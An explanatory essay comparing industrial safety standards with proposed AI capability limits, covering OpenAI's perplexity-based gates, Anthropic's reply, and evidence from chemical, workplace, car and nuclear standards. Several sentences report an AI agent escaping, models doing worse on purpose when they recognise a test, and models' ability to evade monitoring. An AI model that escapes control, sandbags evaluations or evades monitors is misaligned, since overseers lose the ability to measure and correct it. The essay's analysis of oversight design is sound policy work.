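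The rule that *p* × *S* must exceed *c* applies to evaluators as well as to the firms they assess. Suppose an evaluator would lose a client worth $2 million a year if it failed a dangerous model. If the government catches one false pass in five, and losing its licence would cost the evaluator $8 million, the expected cost of passing the model is $1.6 million, which is less than the client is worth. Checking half of all verdicts would raise that expected cost to $4 million, making it more profitable to fail the model. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would have the same effect, because the evaluator would no longer lose the client by failing the model.

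Random assignment of evaluators would be harder for AI than for chimneys because few organisations can evaluate an advanced model, some of them specialise in particular dangers, and developers worry about exposing their secrets to outsiders. A fund that all large developers pay into seems easier to arrange. A second evaluator could at least repeat tests if the developer kept the same version of the model available.

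### OpenAI's proposed limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a possible shared measure of AI capabilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform common safety standards.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Take a text of *N* tokens, and let *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub> be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next. Then

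perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) ÷ *N*)

A lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. The model did as well as one guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, which in the first case is ln 4, or about 1.39.

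OpenAI measures its models on internal program code that they have not seen in training, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50 per cent.

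The limits would work like a series of gates, with each developer promising not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI also said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

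Compared with a working system of inspection, most of the proposal is still blank.

| Step | Dust from a Gujarat chimney | OpenAI's proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Milligrams per cubic metre | Perplexity, perhaps with other measures |
| Test | A standard method with a filter and scales | Predicting unseen text; no shared text yet |
| Pass mark | 150 milligrams | None yet; the first should depend on whether people can still monitor models |
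| Tester | An auditor | Not named |
| Check on the tester | The state regulator | Not named |
| Penalty | Up to closure of the factory | Not named |

The lack of a shared test is a technical problem as well as an organisational one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Two models that each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage predict it equally well, but if one company's method divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this. The companies would still need a body of text that none of their models had seen, and somebody they all trusted to guard it.

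### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Perplexity reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems and use tools. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures from an index of general ability that Anthropic calculates. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

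Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could alter its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, and so stay outside the limit while giving up almost nothing. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

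The first objection has the best support. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. He estimates that models with a constant perplexity improve about half as fast on a capability index as the best of these models (the estimate runs from 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models, especially if a cap made those companies concentrate on other methods.

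Slowing progress by half would still be a large effect for a single metric, and perplexity has advantages over training compute, which SB 53 and the EU AI Act now use to set their thresholds for models. A company that learns to train more efficiently can build a stronger model without crossing a compute threshold, but an honest measurement of perplexity would show the model's lower loss. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around.

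Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers than loss does, but they are harder to measure. A model may do worse on purpose if it recognises a test, and Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about how to judge the extent to which AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also calls for more attention to how much model development AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

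Under a different rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. This avoids part of the measurement problem because an inspector with access to the company's records could check the dates. Someone would still have to decide which models count as new, and two weeks may be too short to find a well-hidden fault.

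Both companies would be bound by whatever test the industry chose, and each knows how its own models score on the candidate tests. That is a reason to let outsiders choose and run the test, with the developers' scientists advising them. Neither company has yet proposed who those outsiders should be.

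## Did harm fall? What studies of past standards found

An honest inspector can establish only that a factory met a standard. To find out whether the standard made anyone safer, researchers have to measure injuries, deaths or pollution and estimate what the levels would have been without it. A few have done this with large samples, and their results range from no visible benefit to hundreds of thousands of lives saved.

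### Who joins, and why it matters

Firms choose whether to adopt a voluntary standard, so adopters may already differ from other firms. For example, careful factories might have 2 injuries a year for every 100 workers, while careless ones have 6. If every careful factory gets a certificate, no careless one does, and nothing else changes, certified factories will have a third as many injuries as the others even though the certificate prevented none. Researchers call this a selection effect. It can also hide a real benefit. If the worst polluters join a programme to repair their reputations, members may pollute more than non-members even while the programme is reducing their pollution. The evidence on PCI DSS had a related flaw, because firms tended to lose their compliant status after a breach.

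One remedy is to match each adopter with a similar firm that did not adopt. Another is to compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If injuries fall from 4 to 3 at certified factories and from 5 to 4.5 at similar uncertified ones, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.5, because the certified factories would presumably have improved by the other 0.5 anyway. The estimate will be wrong if firms seek certificates just as they are improving for some other reason, such as a new manager who cares about safety. A lottery avoids this problem, as in the Gujarat experiment, but regulators seldom hold one.

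### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. A leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Firms had to keep reducing waste, but the codes did not specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. A member of the association's board called this arrangement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

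King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, weighted by toxicity. Because large plants pollute more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others, they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far its reported emissions were above or below the prediction.

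Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Each year they fell a further 0.045 points behind non-members on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.8, which adds up to about a third of a standard deviation over six years. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own past, but that comparison rested on little data because few firms joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed members' improvement, though they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

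The main weakness is that firms reported their own emissions. If members reported more fully at the start, they looked dirtier than they were and had less room to improve. The data also cover pollution rather than accidents. The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later estimated that participating plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxic pollution than similar plants outside the programme, but in separate work they found that participants had fewer accidents. The code may have done more to reduce accidents, the danger that inspired it, than to reduce everyday emissions.

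*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses three things that can go wrong with an industry code. Dirty firms may join to shield themselves from scrutiny (adverse selection). Firms may make less effort after joining because outsiders can't see what they do (moral hazard). And any firm can benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). Responsible Care had few safeguards against any of these problems.

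### Certificates for good management

ISO 14001, first published in 1996, is a standard for environmental management. It requires policies, responsibilities and audits, as the later ISO standard for AI does, but sets no limit on pollution. Firms may declare their own compliance, though ISO encourages them to use an outside auditor. In the standard's early years, setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

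Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification cut the share of time a facility spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

To deal with selection, they first predicted which facilities would join from factors including size, past violations, inspections and neighbourhood. Facilities with a middling record were the most likely to join. They then estimated the effect on compliance, correcting for unmeasured reasons for joining. The correction matters a great deal, because certified facilities spent 11.4 per cent of the time out of compliance and the others 12.5 per cent. That is a difference of only four days a year, so most of the 25 days seems to come from the statistical model.

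The model assumes that a facility's emissions affect its later compliance only by influencing whether it joins. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures rather than limit the amount of pollution. But a badly run plant may well both pollute more and break more rules. Potoski and Prakash report that the result holds without the assumption, though it then depends on the mathematical form of the model.

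In *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion paper on more than 3,000 facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others. But in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu list several studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance, including one by King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak, and suggest that some heavy polluters obtain certificates to ease public pressure and attract fewer inspections.

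ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, is a useful comparison because it was not written to prevent injuries. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't. Adopters were far more likely to stay in business, and those that survived grew faster and paid more. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. The matching could account only for differences recorded in the data, so ambitious management could explain both the certification and the growth. Even so, the tiny effect on injuries is a reason not to rely on a general certificate of good management for safety.

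OHSAS 18001 set requirements for managing health and safety at work until ISO 45001 replaced it. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found a selection effect: certified workplaces had fewer injuries even before certification. After matching these workplaces with similar ones and comparing the changes, they estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent, and cases serious enough to restrict someone's work or move them to another job by 24 per cent.

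The sample was modest, at roughly 300 certified workplaces according to *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, published by BSI, which sells certification. A more serious weakness is that employers record the injuries themselves. David Michaels, a former head of OSHA, told a House committee that the official survey catches an estimated 40 to 70 per cent of workplace injuries. A factory might have 100 injuries a year and record 60. If managers anxious about their certificate let the recorded number slip to 48, injuries would appear to fall by 20 per cent although nobody was safer. The records could equally understate an improvement, because a firm that takes safety seriously may start to record injuries it used to miss.

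*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found a similar result among 211 publicly listed American manufacturers. Safety improved after certification, most of all where operations were complex and a fault in one step could quickly disrupt the next.

### Standards with the law behind them

When a standard is compulsory, every firm has to comply, which removes one kind of selection bias but leaves researchers without non-complying firms for comparison. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has set car safety standards since the late 1960s, therefore estimates what would have happened if cars had lacked the required equipment.

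Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, describes the method. NHTSA first estimates how much each technology reduces the risk of death, and then applies these estimates to its records of fatal crashes. For a single device, if *D* people died in vehicles that had it and the device cuts the risk of death by a fraction *e*, then

lives saved = *D* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

If 55 people die despite having a device that cuts the risk of death by 45 per cent, 100 would have died without it, so the device saved 45 lives. If the true reduction is 40 per cent, it saved only about 37. The total therefore depends heavily on the estimates of effectiveness, most of which come from the agency that wrote the rules.

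NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. This overstates their effect, because manufacturers made some of the safety improvements voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates voluntary improvements from those made because of the requirements. Safety technologies cost about $1 trillion over the period and brought net benefits of $16.3 trillion, counting lost quality of life. The requirements account for 63 per cent of those net benefits, or roughly $10 trillion.

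Any such split depends on a guess about what manufacturers would have done without the rule. Suppose 60 per cent of new cars have a device when a rule makes it compulsory. If the share would have stayed at 60 per cent, the rule accounts for the device in the other 40 per cent of cars. If the share would have risen to 90 per cent anyway, the rule accounts for only 10 per cent. Other laws contributed too. Federal standards required belts in new cars from 1968, but no state required adults to wear them until the mid-1980s. Still, the benefits are so much larger than the costs that the standards would look worthwhile even if NHTSA had overstated their share several times over.

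Workplace inspections provide cleaner evidence because California's safety regulator chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random, which makes it unlikely that those workplaces were already safer or about to improve. According to *OSHA Inspections* (2012), Michael Toffel and David Levine found that injury rates fell 9.4 per cent at inspected firms compared with uninspected ones. The cost of medical care and lost wages fell by 26 per cent, and they found no sign that inspection hurt the companies. However, the law already applied to every firm, so the experiment measured the value of inspection rather than of the rules themselves.

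### Nuclear operators policing one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards for running a plant and sends teams to inspect its members. The operators feared that another accident anywhere could end the industry, and the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

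Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox's summary of the argument, it helped that the industry was small, that regulation limited competition between its members, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stood behind the institute as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the Commission its assessment of a troubled plant. The Commission then made its own inspections and ordered one shutdown. Responsible Care had neither outside inspectors nor a regulator to call on.

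Rees studied a single industry in depth and had no comparison group, because every operator belonged to INPO. The Commission also tightened its own rules after the accident, and operators improved their training and equipment, so it is impossible to tell how much INPO added to safety. Later data are encouraging but can't isolate INPO's effect either. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have usually produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. This suggests fewer breakdowns, but it measures reliability rather than safety.

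In 2014, the economist Catherine Hausman tested one of the supposed conditions, limited competition. About half of the country's reactors had passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Hausman compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety did not deteriorate after the transfer, and improved on some measures. Limited competition may therefore have mattered less than Rees thought, at least once the inspections were well established.

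### What the successes have in common

| Case | Author | Sanction | Checker | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Trade association | Expulsion, which it had not used | The firm itself | No faster reduction in toxic emissions than at non-members |
| ISO 14001 | ISO committee | Loss of the certificate | Usually an auditor the firm pays | About 25 fewer days a year in violation; mixed results on emissions |
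| ISO 9001 | ISO committee | Loss of the certificate | An auditor the firm pays | Slightly lower injury rates; no fall in injury costs |
| OHSAS 18001 | Standards bodies and certifiers | Loss of the certificate | An auditor the firm pays | 20 per cent fewer injuries and illnesses |
| US vehicle standards | Federal agency | Recalls and fines | The manufacturer, with some government tests | More than 860,000 deaths prevented, some by voluntary measures |
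| Random workplace inspections | Government | Fines | Government inspectors | 9.4 per cent fewer injuries |
| INPO | Nuclear operators | Pressure from other operators; referral to the regulator | INPO's inspection teams | Safety probably improved; no separate estimate of INPO's share |

Most of the successes had a checker from outside the firm and a penalty that the firm could not waive. Andrew King reaches much the same view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), finding that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on clear and impartial evaluation. King adds that they have a forum where members can negotiate new rules as circumstances change.

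Both features have exceptions. Car makers certify their own vehicles, without outside approval before sale. That seems to work because NHTSA can buy a car, crash it and order a recall, and because crashes on the road expose defects. OHSAS 18001 carried no legal penalty, and firms paid their own auditors, yet injuries fell. Perhaps firms gained enough from fewer injuries to want the system to work, and the standard mainly gave them a method.

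Who wrote a standard seems to matter less than what the standard was for. Industry wrote both Responsible Care and INPO's standards, with very different results. ISO 9001 and OHSAS 18001 had similar audits and penalties, but only OHSAS 18001 was about injuries, and it had a much larger effect on them.

Seven cases can suggest a rule but not establish one. Responsible Care lacked both an outside checker and a usable penalty, so we can't tell from its poor results which would have helped. The outcomes also differ too much to rank, since there is no way to convert 25 days of legal compliance into a number of injuries. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States, which has unusually good public records of pollution and injuries. Researchers study standards that leave data, and journals may prefer studies that find an effect. It is reasonable to expect a standard with outside checks and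 real penalties to do better than one without them, but it may still fail.

### Were things improving anyway?

A sceptic can argue that standards mostly record improvements already under way. Better steel and welding reduced boiler explosions alongside the boiler code, and cheap certificates had begun to spread web encryption before browsers warned about unencrypted pages. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the chemical industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Emissions weighted by toxicity fell by nearly half during the decade King and Lenox studied. A trade association that looked only at its own members could have credited its code with that fall.

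The sceptic is probably right about many voluntary codes and partly right about cars, but a standard can still be useful when the best firms are ahead of it. Electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, was already in many American cars before a federal standard required it in all new ones from the 2012 model year. The standard extended it to cars that might otherwise have been sold without it. The results of the random inspections are harder for the sceptic to explain, because any general improvement would have reached inspected and uninspected firms alike.

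AI will be harder to study than any of these cases. Viswanathan and colleagues could use two decades of records from workplaces that changed slowly, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. AI has no count of harms comparable even to the incomplete injury surveys, and developers still disagree about how to measure what their models can do. The worst harms may also be too rare to detect statistically in time. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent a year and a safety standard did nothing to reduce it, there would still be a 35 per cent chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of ten years without one, and the standard would appear to have worked.
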